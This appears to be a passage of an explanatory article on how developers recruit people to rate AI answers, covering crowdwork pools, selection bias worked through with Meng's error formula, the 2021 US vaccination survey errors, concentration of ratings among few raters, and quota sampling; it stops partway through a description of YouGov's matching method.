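# Who rates AI answers: crowdwork pools, representative samples and citizens' panels

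## How the choice of raters sets the standard

Raters read answers from an AI model and record which ones they think are better. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these judgments to train models toward answers that people like and to compare models. Developers can check a sum or a piece of code by other means, but they must rely mostly on raters to judge answers to questions on which people's values differ. How a developer recruits raters therefore affects which answers to those questions count as good.

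Researchers and companies find raters in four main ways. A convenience pool takes whoever is easy to reach, in practice mostly paid workers on crowdwork platforms, with no control over how well they represent the population. A quota sample also consists of volunteers, but the organiser recruits a set number from each category, such as women or people over 65. It is census-matched if those numbers are based on census figures. For a probability sample, the organiser draws people at random from a list, such as a register of postal addresses, so everyone on the list has a known, nonzero chance of being invited. A deliberative mini-public is a small group, picked by lottery to resemble the population, whose members hear evidence and debate with one another before they judge.

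Crowdwork pools and representative samples can overlap. PRISM, a survey of what people want from AI, collected responses from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which reanalyses the PRISM data, notes that these crowdworkers included census-representative samples for the UK and the US.

### From a choice to a score

The usual unit of data is the preference rating. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks one, or marks on a scale how much better one is than the other. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the practical reason for working this way: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. The developer pools the choices and fits a second model to them, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number.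 In its standard form, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair of answers, if 58% of raters chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 0.58/0.42, or about 0.32. If the raters split evenly, the gap is zero and the reward model favours neither answer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Much of what the raters thought is lost in this process. Some early projects had raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and then, as Lambert notes, kept only which answer they preferred.

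Pooled choices can also be used to test models. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. In both training and testing, the pooled judgments form a reference standard against which developers score a model's answers.

AI systems now do much of the rating that people once did. According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading developers knows how they balance human and AI feedback, though these companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Even when an AI judges answers, its developer has to take the standard on matters of values from people, either those who rated answers or those who wrote the judge's instructions.

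Suppose a user asks whether the law should allow doctors to help terminally ill patients to die. Two answers both set out the debate, but answer A gives most space to the patient's right to decide, and answer B to the pressure that a legal option might put on old and disabled people. Both are accurate, civil and equally long. In one pool of raters, seven in ten prefer A, while in another only four in ten do.

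Neither pool is mistaken, because no source can settle what the law should be. If the user had asked what year the Dutch law on assisted dying took effect, the statute book would show whether the majority was right. A model trained on the first pool will lean toward A, so it will score well with that pool and badly with the second. A developer who wants to correct one of the pools can only consult other people or argue about which population ought to count, which is a separate question. A question is contested in this sense when informed people disagree on it because their values differ, and more information would not bring them to agree.

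Developers limit raters' discretion with written guidelines, some of them very long. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters apply the preferences they are given or their own. If the guidelines don't cover assisted dying, raters can rely only on their own views.

### From the population to the raters

Survey statisticians distinguish between the people a survey is about and the people who answer it. The target population is everyone whose preferences the reference standard is meant to reflect, such as all adults in a country. The sampling frame is the list or pool from which an organiser can draw raters. The sample is the people the organiser selects from that frame, and the respondents are those who actually provide ratings. People drop out at each step, seldom at random.

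*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) applies this scheme, which statisticians call total survey error, to the training of AI on human judgments. Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out members of the target population (under-coverage) or includes people who do not belong to it (over-coverage). Drawing a random sample from the frame adds sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Non-response occurs when some of the people selected refuse or are unable to take part. The paper also counts those who take part but skip sensitive questions, and with AI answers the sensitive questions will often be the contested ones.

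*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI systems could have experiences, illustrates these steps. Its target population was people who study AI. Its sampling frame was a list of email addresses, partly scraped from the web, for researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2022. People in the field who published nothing there that year could not be invited. Of those who received an invitation, 6.2% entered the final sample, a total of 582 people. The invitation mentioned AI but not the survey's topic, which was a sensible precaution because researchers with a special interest in machine consciousness would otherwise have had more reason to reply than their colleagues. Even so, the views of the other 94% may differ from those of the 582.

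Raters on a crowdwork platform select themselves twice. They first decide whether to join the platform, and those who join form the sampling frame. They then decide whether to take a given rating task, so nobody draws a sample. Visitors to a public site such as Arena also select themselves.

### How much error selection causes

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) split the error of a sample average into three factors to work out when a very large pool can make up for these problems.

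The derivation is short. Give every member of the target population a 1 if their answer is in the data and a 0 if it is not. The difference between the average answer in the data and the average answer in the population then equals the covariance between these ones and zeros and the answers, divided by f, the share of the population in the data. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves

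error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This is only algebra, so it holds exactly for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers match what people really think. Raters who click through carelessly, or who choose what they think the developer wants, cause a different kind of error.

The last factor, σ, is the spread of answers in the population. If everybody agrees, σ is zero and one rater is enough. For a choice between two answers, σ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the population splits evenly, so closely divided questions are the hardest to measure.

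The middle factor depends on what fraction of the population is in the data. It is zero when everybody is included, about 0.1 at 99% of the population, 1 at one half, and about 10 at 1%. The statistics blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that a 99% sample gives almost no error even if the selection was somewhat biased. Almost all big samples are tiny fractions of the population, so they don't come close to that, though people mistakenly expect them to.

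The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between taking part and the answer. It is positive if people who prefer answer A are more likely to be in the data than people who prefer B, and negative if they are less likely. A random draw is the only recruitment method that guarantees ρ will be close to zero. With a random draw, ρ is typically around one divided by the square root of the population size, or about 0.00006 for 260 million people.

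Suppose a pool of 10,000 raters is meant to represent 260 million adults, roughly the adult population of the United States, and these adults are evenly split between the two answers on assisted dying. Let ρ be 0.001, which in most fields would count as no correlation. The middle factor is √(259,990,000/10,000), or about 161, and σ is 0.5, so the error is 0.001 × 161 × 0.5, or about 0.08. About 58% of the pool therefore prefers answer A, compared with 50% of all the adults.

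A simple random sample of about 38 people would typically have an error of 8 percentage points. Statisticians call this number the pool's effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. Meng derives an approximate formula for it, f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which gives 38 with these figures. The pool is worse than a random sample of 38 in one respect, because it errs toward A every time. Random samples are as likely to err toward B as toward A, so the average of many would be close to the truth.

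The usual margin of error does not reveal the problem. For 10,000 raters it is about one percentage point either way, so the developer would report support for A at between 57% and 59%, well above 50%.

A correlation as small as 0.001 can have this effect because it can reflect a real difference in how often people join the pool. In the example, about 45 in every million people who prefer A are in the pool, against 32 in every million who prefer B. Those who prefer A joined at 1.38 times the rate of the others, a noticeable but not unusual difference. The correlation is tiny only because nearly everyone in both groups stayed out.

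A reward model fitted to the judgments of all 260 million adults would give A and B equal scores. If it were fitted to the pool's judgments, the scores would differ by about 0.32, the natural logarithm of 1.38. The entire gap comes from who joined the pool, but the developer would train the language model on it as if the public had a preference.

#### What a larger pool changes

If ρ stayed at 0.001, having 100,000 raters would reduce the error to about 2.5 points. But a developer who recruits ten times as many people through the same channel has no reason to expect ρ to stay the same. If those who prefer A still join at 1.38 times the rate of the others, the share for A remains 58%, the error remains 8 points, ρ rises to about 0.003, and the effective sample size is still 38. Only the apparent margin of error improves, shrinking to about a third of a point around the wrong figure. Meng calls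 this the big data paradox. His example is the 2016 US presidential election, where a large survey implied a ρ of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Reducing ρ is the better use of resources. The effective sample size varies with the inverse square of ρ, so cutting this correlation by a fifth raises the sample size by more than half, from 38 to 60 in the example.

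#### When a skewed pool does no harm

The same formula shows that many unrepresentative pools can still give accurate results. If taking part is unrelated to the answer, ρ is zero and so is the error. Suppose graduates are heavily over-represented among raters judging which of two answers is easier to read. If graduates and non-graduates split in the same proportions on that question, the over-representation does not affect the result. Meng therefore insists that data quality is always quality for a particular purpose. The same pool can be good for judging clarity but poor for judging answers about assisted dying if, say, religious people are less likely both to sign up for the platform and to prefer answer A. Checking the pool's age and sex against the census would not reveal this problem, because that check does not cover religion.

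It is also hard to know which case applies. The data cover only people who took part, so they contain no direct information on how those people differ from those who did not. Finding ρ requires the true population figure from another source, such as the result of an election, and there is no equivalent for preferences between AI answers.

### The vaccination surveys

In the spring of 2021, large surveys were asking American adults every week whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine dose, and the results could be checked against the counts of doses given that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three online surveys with the CDC count. The largest was run by the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, the second largest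 by the US Census Bureau, and the smallest by the news outlet Axios and the polling firm Ipsos.

| Survey | Respondents | Sampling frame | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | Census Bureau addresses with a known email or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | Ipsos's standing panel, recruited by post from a national address list | 4.2 points |

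The smaller the survey, the more accurate it was. In April 2021 the Facebook survey had a quarter of a million respondents a week but an effective sample size below 10. By May the Household Pulse's effective sample size was fewer than 750 people, more than 99% below its nominal size. The confidence intervals of the small Axios–Ipsos survey contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the Facebook survey missed it and were too narrow to see on the chart.

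Education explains part of the error, because it was related both to taking part in the survey and to being vaccinated. Adults with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of the population but 21% of the Facebook sample in late March. In the Household Pulse data for the same weeks, 39% of that group had received a first dose, compared with 67% of people with a postgraduate degree. The Facebook survey's weighting, which counts some respondents more than others to match the population, left education out. Other factors must also have contributed, because the Household Pulse did weight for education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect party allegiance and rural residence, but neither survey asked people about their party.

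How people were recruited seems to have mattered more than how their answers were weighted afterwards. When the researchers reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to approximate the Facebook survey's method, its estimate was 2 points too high. The Facebook survey's estimate for the same period was 11 points too high.

The CDC's count had gaps and delays, but even a 5% error in it would leave the Facebook survey 14 to 20 points off. Axios–Ipsos worded its question differently, which may explain some of the difference. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the researchers examined also missed the benchmark, so a small sample doesn't ensure accuracy. The 17-point error would not necessarily apply to ratings of AI answers, because ρ depends on the question and on how people are recruited.

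The team behind the Facebook survey had said that it was meant for comparisons over time and between places, and that single estimates needed care. A developer could similarly argue that ratings only have to show whether the new model beats the old one. This defence holds up only in part, because both big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Their rankings of the fifty states agreed poorly with the CDC's in March (a rank correlation of 0.31 for the Facebook survey, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and much better in May (0.78). Comparisons from a skewed sample can therefore be right, but without the CDC's figures nobody could have known that the May rankings were more accurate than the March ones.

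Bradley and colleagues also ask at which step each survey stopped resembling the country, because an early loss can do far more damage than a late one. The error, in units of a random sample's standard error, is ρ multiplied by the square root of the population at the step where the selection happens. If the households for which the Census Bureau had no email or mobile number differ from the rest, the relevant population is all 255 million adults, and the multiplier is about 16,000. If the bias began only with refusals among the million or so people the bureau contacted, the multiplier would be about 1,000. Axios–Ipsos started from a panel built on a national address list, gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home, and got answers from about half of those it asked. Its main losses may have come among the roughly 2,000 people it invited, which would make the multiplier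 about 45. The Facebook survey probably stopped resembling the population at the first step, because it drew only on Facebook users. A crowdwork platform is exposed at the same step because its members all signed themselves up.

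## Convenience pools on crowdwork platforms

Crowdwork platforms are online marketplaces for small paid tasks. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005, "requesters" posted work such as surveys, content moderation and labelling data for AI, and approved workers did it for a set price per task. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that the platform once had more than 500,000 registered workers. Kauffman worked there full time before becoming an organiser for Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group.

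A person passes through several stages between hearing of a platform and rating an AI answer, and each stage favours some people over others.

### From signing up to rating

People who sign up need a computer, a good command of the language the tasks use, and a reason to want piecework. Kauffman joined in 2015 after an illness meant she had to work from home. She writes that the work was marketed to single parents, caregivers, people with disabilities and others who could not easily take an ordinary job. Some of these people have an unusual stake in questions such as assisted dying, so having too many of them in a pool could shift its ratings on those questions in either direction.

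A developer may then give applicants a trial task. This can catch people who don't read the answers, but it can also select for opinions if the developer grades the trial by comparing applicants' choices with those of its own staff. Suppose half the applicants lean toward answers like A in the assisted-dying example and half toward answers like B. The trial has ten items and a pass mark of eight. On eight items, one answer is plainly better, and every applicant has a 90% chance of picking it. The other two are contested. The staff prefer the A-like answer on both, and applicants follow their own leaning. Someone who leans toward A needs six of the eight clear items and has a 96% chance of passing. Someone who leans toward B needs all eight and has a 43% chance. Of those who pass, 69% lean toward A, even though both groups were equally careful. The developer can avoid this by leaving contested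 items out of the trial.

Those who pass must stay in good standing. Requesters on Mechanical Turk could reject work, and they could limit a task to workers with a high approval rate, the share of a worker's past work that requesters had accepted. The approval rate is a rough measure of skill when a task has a right answer, but on a contested question it gives workers a reason to guess what the requester wants. Kauffman also describes mass rejections of work, suspensions caused by faulty algorithms, and security rules that could ban people for sharing an internet address with someone in their household. Errors like these remove people for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ratings, and the address bans most affect those who live with other workers.

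Platforms commonly offer a task to everyone who qualifies until enough people have taken it. The places go to people who are online when the task appears and who watch for new work, so full-time workers get more of them than people who log in occasionally. Payment per task increases this imbalance because it rewards speed. A rater who spends five minutes weighing two answers about assisted dying earns a fifth as much per hour as one who decides in a minute.

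Small biases at each stage multiply, so the pool can be skewed even if no single stage looks badly biased. If people who prefer A pass each of four stages at 1.08 times the rate of people who prefer B, they enter the pool at about 1.36 times the rate. That is almost the ratio that turned an even split into 58% for A in the earlier example.

### Who rated the early datasets

In the United States, Mechanical Turk's workers were on average younger, better educated, more liberal and less religious than other adults. The raters in early research on language models had a similar profile where researchers recorded one. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers on human feedback, 50 of which used it to steer large language models. Almost all relied on crowdworkers, recruited through Mechanical Turk, the freelance marketplace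 Upwork, or the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI. In the papers that gave details, the raters were overwhelmingly English speakers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees. Kirk and colleagues found solid documentation, such as a demographic breakdown, in only nine of the 50.

In most of the papers, the pools were also small, with fewer than 100 people guiding or evaluating a model. This group includes InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, whose developers recruited raters through Scale AI. In at least 13 papers, the authors did some of the work themselves, such as writing example prompts, setting starter questions or judging the results.

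Within these small groups, a few people did much of the rating. Kirk and colleagues report that 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback in a 2022 dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. In the data for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that looked up its answers on the web, five people supplied half.

#### Counting the effective raters

A reward model in its standard form gives every recorded choice the same weight, so a person who makes 4% of the choices has 4% of the vote. To see what this costs in accuracy, treat each rater as having a fixed leaning on a contested question and suppose that the raters are a random draw from the population. If rater i contributes w_i ratings, the random error of the pooled result equals that of a pool in which everyone contributes equally and which has this many members:

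effective number of raters = (Σw)² / Σw²

In a pool of 200 people where 20 give 80% of the ratings, each of the 20 has a weight of 0.04 and each of the other 180 has a weight of about 0.0011. The weights sum to 1 and their squares sum to about 0.0322, so the pool is about as precise as 31 equal contributors (1/0.0322). On an evenly divided question, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, compared with 7 for 200 equal contributors. One heavy rater who switches from A to B moves the result by four points.

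Recruiting more occasional raters would barely increase the effective number of raters. As long as 20 people give 80% of the ratings, the squares of their weights sum to at least 0.032, so the effective number can't exceed 31.25 even if thousands of others supply the rest. In WebGPT, five people gave half the ratings, so the squares of their weights sum to at least 0.05 and the effective number can't exceed 20.

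When a few people do a large share of the ratings, the result is erratic, in addition to having the one-sided error that Meng's formula describes. Both problems can occur together because the people who rate the most are those with the most time and need for the work, and their views may differ from those of people who do a few tasks and leave.

Developers can at least limit concentration easily, by capping the number of ratings they keep from each person. If the 200 people in the example gave 10,000 ratings, a cap of 50 per person would leave about 3,000 ratings but raise the effective number of raters from 31 to about 125. Setting the cap before collection starts is cheaper, because the platform can then offer the other 7,000 tasks to new people.

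The influence of a few dominant raters also depends on the developer's instructions. WebGPT's guidelines aimed to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible, while Anthropic let raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness as they saw fit. That freedom lets a broad pool express its differences, but in Anthropic's data the meaning of both words came largely from 20 people. Strict guidelines would have left those people less room for interpretation, but would have given more of the decision to whoever wrote the guidelines. Kirk and colleagues also list several projects in which raters often disagreed despite strict guidelines.

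### The move from open platforms to vendors

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026 and told users in late August that the platform would shut permanently on 30 September. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that AI laboratories now tend to use specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts for difficult judgments. Researchers also recruit on Prolific, a platform for paid studies that offers both ordinary samples and samples matched to the census.

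Unlike Mechanical Turk, a vendor assigns tasks to raters instead of letting them compete for open ones, and it can check identity and qualifications that Mechanical Turk's requesters had to take on trust. Its raters may therefore judge medical or legal answers much better. But a vendor that hires for expertise has no reason to match the public's religion or politics, and the people it hires still chose to apply. Unless the developer specifies whom the raters should resemble, they remain a convenience pool, and may resemble the general public less than Mechanical Turk's workers did.

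Outsiders can seldom tell who rates an AI company's models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents behind six families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen). The companies mostly explain the form of the rating task, such as whether raters compare answers or edit them. They give limited detail on how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might influence the data. Chalkidis also criticises recent documents for not disclosing at all how the companies collected human feedback. The survey only covers releases up to GPT-5 in August 2025.

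Some of the oldest pools are among the best documented. Kirk and colleagues credit nine papers with solid documentation, including the InstructGPT paper and the Anthropic paper. These pools are easy to criticise because the developers published figures about their raters. Without similar figures for current models, no one outside the companies can calculate an effective number of raters, or even say which country's adults the raters might represent. Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching a pseudonymous identifier to each piece of feedback, so that anyone with the data could work out how concentrated the ratings were without learning who the raters are.

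### Volunteers and unwitting raters

Some projects use unpaid raters. OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project of 2023, asked volunteers to write and rank answers, and Arena collects votes from visitors to its website. Because volunteers aren't working for money, they aren't under pressure to work fast and don't fear having their work rejected. They take part because they are interested in AI and have free time. This may make them good judges of which of two answers solves a programming problem, but there is no reason to expect their views on assisted dying to match the public's.

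Visitors to Arena also write their own prompts, so they select the questions as well as the answers. A contested topic enters the data only when somebody raises it, and people who raise it may hold stronger views than those who don't. A developer who commissions paid ratings can put the same question to every rater. A popular website can gather far more votes than any crowdwork budget would buy, but a large number of self-selected answers gives little protection against bias, as the Facebook vaccination survey showed.

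Other people have become raters without knowing it. Several projects in the review by Kirk and colleagues used votes on Reddit, a discussion site, or Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Developers have trained a reward model first on such votes and then on comparisons by paid raters. Upvotes show what pleased the members of one forum who happened to read a post. Those members may have voted out of agreement, amusement or loyalty, and they were not judging how an AI system should answer the public.

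### Raters who have no settled view

A recorded choice may not reflect a preference. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person has no opinion but gives one because the question calls for it. Rating tasks invite such answers because, as Kirk and colleagues note, most give raters no way to say that neither answer is good. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in existing data. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described earlier.) The paper's most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

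For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people on Prolific and had each of them score the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). A language model had written the prompts in graded versions, from innocent to plainly dangerous. The researchers deliberately chose mostly middling ones, aiming to take 84% from the middle five of the eleven grades. The prompts are therefore mostly hard cases, and results from them don't carry over to ordinary chatbot traffic.

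Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random

A value near 1 means a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their scores would. The researchers split the raters at the median of this measure. They then simulated a small rating project by repeatedly drawing five people and calling a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

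Filtering out the inconsistent raters therefore flipped 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3%. The headline figure is higher, probably because it adds the two counts, for a total of 28, or 18.7%. The paper's discussion refers to removing only the most inconsistent raters, but the simulation removes half of all raters. The paper gives no figure for removing a random half, which would show how many verdicts on borderline prompts flip simply because the group of raters changes.

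The measure also has a weakness, because it compares scores for different prompts, and the prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater who scores a mild question about privacy at 10 and a plan for stalking someone at 95 will look inconsistent, while a rater who gives everything in the theme 95 will look reliable. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as evidence that unstable raters make the pooled standard more permissive. The formula could account for part of this gap, since scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

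Repeated exchanges give better evidence of how consistently people rate. In the PRISM data, one person saw the same polite offer of help in reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, mostly because the exchange was too trivial to have a view on. The harm data included three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons on these pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Because the exact percentage depends on one researcher's judgment of which prompts were equivalent, it is less certain than the finding that raters can be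 inconsistent.

Neither dataset shows that crowdworkers are less consistent than other people. The classic evidence on non-attitudes comes from surveys of public opinion, and a random sample of adults might be just as inconsistent. Recruiting a more representative group would not solve the problem. Screening by background wouldn't either, because age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent. A developer can detect the problem by showing raters some items twice. The paper estimates that repeating 5% of items in a project of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

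Consistency is an imperfect test of a rater's judgment, because people can misread a question the same way twice, or waver between two answers on assisted dying after thinking hard about it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgments people form on the spot carry some information, and recommend treating them with caution rather than discarding them. A developer who dropped everyone who wavers would change the target population from all adults to adults with firm opinions.

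### Raters who consult a chatbot

A rater can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its choice. The Decoder mentions a 2023 study that found many crowdworkers were using language models for their tasks, and says this undermined Mechanical Turk's value as a source of human data. Raters paid per task have an obvious incentive to do this, and today's models are far better at such tasks than those of 2023.

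On a contested question, raters who consult a chatbot shift the result toward the answer it tends to pick, whereas random clicking shifts it toward an even split. Suppose a pool is evenly divided between A and B, but a fifth of the ratings come from people who consult the same chatbot, which picks A nine times in ten. The recorded share for A is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, or 58%. The chatbot's choices depend on its own developer's raters and guidelines, so one company's standards influence another's.

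If the chatbot consistently leans one way, the people who consult it are in effect a single rater who supplies a fifth of the ratings. By the formula for concentration, the effective number of raters then can't exceed 25, however many accounts there are. The developer's records would still show a diverse pool, because the accounts would look like separate people with different backgrounds.

Checks for consistency may worsen the problem of raters delegating their work to chatbots. A chatbot's output doesn't suffer from fatigue or skimming, and it will often give the same verdict twice, so a developer who keeps the most consistent raters could keep those who delegate and drop some who judge the answers themselves. A chatbot can also pass the usual attention checks, which ask for a particular response to prove that someone read the instructions. A vendor that knows its raters and supervises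 their work has an advantage over an open marketplace here, though supervision does not make the raters more representative.

### Whether successful experiments vindicate the pools

Survey experiments provide a good defence of convenience pools. In these experiments, researchers randomly divide participants into groups, show each group a different text, and measure how far their answers differ. Mullinix, Leeper, Druckman and Freese (2015) compared the results of 20 such experiments on Mechanical Turk and on national probability samples, and found a correlation of 0.75. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, used online convenience samples to repeat 27 experiments first run on nationally representative samples. Across 101,745 individual responses, the results were very similar, despite obvious differences in participants.

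Whether these experiments justify using crowdworkers to rate AI answers depends on why they replicated. Coppock and colleagues attribute the match to low treatment effect heterogeneity. The texts had similar effects on different kinds of people, so it made little difference who took part.

Suppose the population consists of two equal groups. In one, 70% prefer answer A on assisted dying, and in the other 30% do, so the population is evenly split. The first group makes up 80% of a crowdwork pool, which therefore reports 62% for A. Now the developer edits answer A in one of two ways:

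| | Population | Crowdwork pool |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A before any edit | 50% | 62% |
| Change if a clearer layout gains 5 points in both groups | +5 points | +5 points |
| Change if a new argument gains 10 points in the first group and loses 10 in the second | 0 | +6 points |

The pool measures the effect of the layout correctly even though its starting figure is 12 points too high. The same is true in most of the replicated experiments, which supports using crowdworkers to test whether shorter sentences or a list of sources improve an answer. The new argument, by contrast, appears to improve the answer in the pool but makes no improvement in the population.

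A preference for answer A over answer B is a difference in how much people like them, so the defence of convenience pools doesn't fail simply because experiments measure differences while a reference standard needs levels. If nearly everyone prefers the clearer of two answers, a skewed pool will identify it. But the replications depend on people responding in similar ways, and on contested questions people's values pull them toward different answers. Krupnikov and Levine (2014) found a correlation of only 0.41 between results on Mechanical Turk and in samples from the polling firm YouGov when they expected a text to affect different groups differently.

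A reward model learns how strongly raters prefer an answer, as well as which answer they prefer. A pool that correctly identified the more popular answer but exaggerated its lead would therefore still teach the model too strong a preference.

Disagreement between groups within a pool is a warning sign that developers can check for in their own data. Li and colleagues found that, among raters on Prolific, people with more education, men and liberals tended to give lower harm scores, while people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ones. If graduates and liberals are over-represented among raters, the pool's standard of harm will tend to be too lenient. The effect may be modest, since such traits, without their interactions, explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation came from the prompts, which ranged from harmless to dangerous.

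Such a check can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because it covers only the traits the developer recorded and the groups present in reasonable numbers.

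## Quota and census-matched samples

A developer who finds too many young people in a crowdwork pool can limit how many of them take part. Suppose 65% of adults under 35 and 45% of older adults prefer answer A to a question about assisted dying, and under-35s make up 30% of the adult population. Then 51% of all adults prefer A. In a pool where 60% of raters are under 35, 57% prefer A. If the developer reserves 70% of the places for older raters, the share falls to 51%, as long as the volunteers in each age group have the same preferences as the rest of that group.

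Several collections of human judgments on AI answers, among them PRISM, HUMAINE and Community Alignment, use samples that their organisers balanced in this way.

### How organisers fill the categories

To build a quota sample, the organiser chooses attributes, such as age and sex, and looks up what share of the population falls into each category. The organiser multiplies each share by the sample size to get the number of places in that category. Volunteers then fill the places, and the organiser closes each category once it is full.

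Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, available only for the UK and the US, automates these steps. The standard version sorts people by five age brackets, two sexes and five broad ethnic groups, which makes 50 cells, such as Black women aged 25 to 34. Prolific uses census figures to decide how many places each cell gets, with a minimum of one. In a sample of 300, the smallest allowed, a cell may therefore contain only one person. Researchers can replace ethnicity with party allegiance or region.

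Within a cell, places go mainly to whoever comes first, so people who watch for new work and are online when it appears still have an advantage. But they compete only with others of the same age, sex and ethnicity. Some cells fill slowly because few of their members use the platform. If places in these cells are still open after 48 hours, the researcher can lift the age limits, which opens a place for an Asian woman in one age bracket to Asian women of any age.

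Prolific also gives researchers a formula for the "accuracy" of a finished sample, the share of quota requirements it meets. In the company's example, 1,000 people have three requirements each. If 900 meet all three, 80 meet two and 20 meet one, the sample meets 2,880 of 3,000 requirements and is 96% accurate. The formula measures only how well the sample fits its quotas, so a sample could score 100% and still be ten points off on a question about assisted dying.

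Wide categories can also leave groups out of a sample. Prolific's oldest bracket is 55 and over, so people in their late fifties could fill it entirely. A developer who wanted to know what people in their eighties think of answers about assisted dying might then have nobody of that age in the sample.

Quotas also control how many people from each group take part, but not how many ratings each person contributes to the reward model's training data. If under-35s fill 30% of the places but each gives twice as many ratings as an older rater, they supply 46% of the ratings. The developer therefore needs a cap on ratings per person as well as quotas.

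### Single and combined quotas

An organiser can set quotas on each attribute separately or, as Prolific does, on combinations. Separate quotas are easier to fill, but they leave the combinations uncontrolled. In this invented example, the sample has the right share of under-35s and the right share of graduates, yet it contains no young people without a degree:

| | Population | Sample |
|---|---|---|
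| Under 35, graduate | 12% | 30% |
| Under 35, not a graduate | 18% | 0% |
| 35 or over, graduate | 23% | 5% |
| 35 or over, not a graduate | 47% | 65% |
| **All under 35** | 30% | 30% |
| **All graduates** | 35% | 35% |

Such a sample could easily arise on a platform where most young members are students or recent graduates. Whether it distorts the result depends on how age and education affect the answers. Suppose 40% of older non-graduates prefer answer A, a degree adds 10 points at any age, and being under 35 adds 20 points with or without a degree. The share for A is then 49.5% in both the population and the sample, because only the totals for each attribute matter when the effects add up. If only 30% of young non-graduates prefer A, instead of 60%, the population's share drops to 44.1%, but the sample's stays at 49.5% because it includes nobody from that group.

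Combined quotas prevent this, but the number of cells grows quickly. Adding four levels of education to Prolific's 50 cells would make 200, and adding four regions would make 800. A sample of 1,000 would have little more than one place per cell, and many cells would have no volunteers. Early pollsters faced the same difficulty. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) breaks down a national sample of 2,523 people by sex, age, race, occupation, economic level, education, region and size of town, each listed separately. Combining only the first seven would have produced 1,152 cells.

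### Matching people instead of filling cells

The polling firm YouGov avoids the problem by looking for similar people instead of exact members of a cell. YouGov (2024) describes the method in two stages. The firm first draws a random target sample from the records of the American Community Survey, a large official survey that describes the US population. The people in these records never answer YouGov's questions, and serve only as a template. For each of them, YouGov then finds the most similar person among its own volunteers, using

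distance = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

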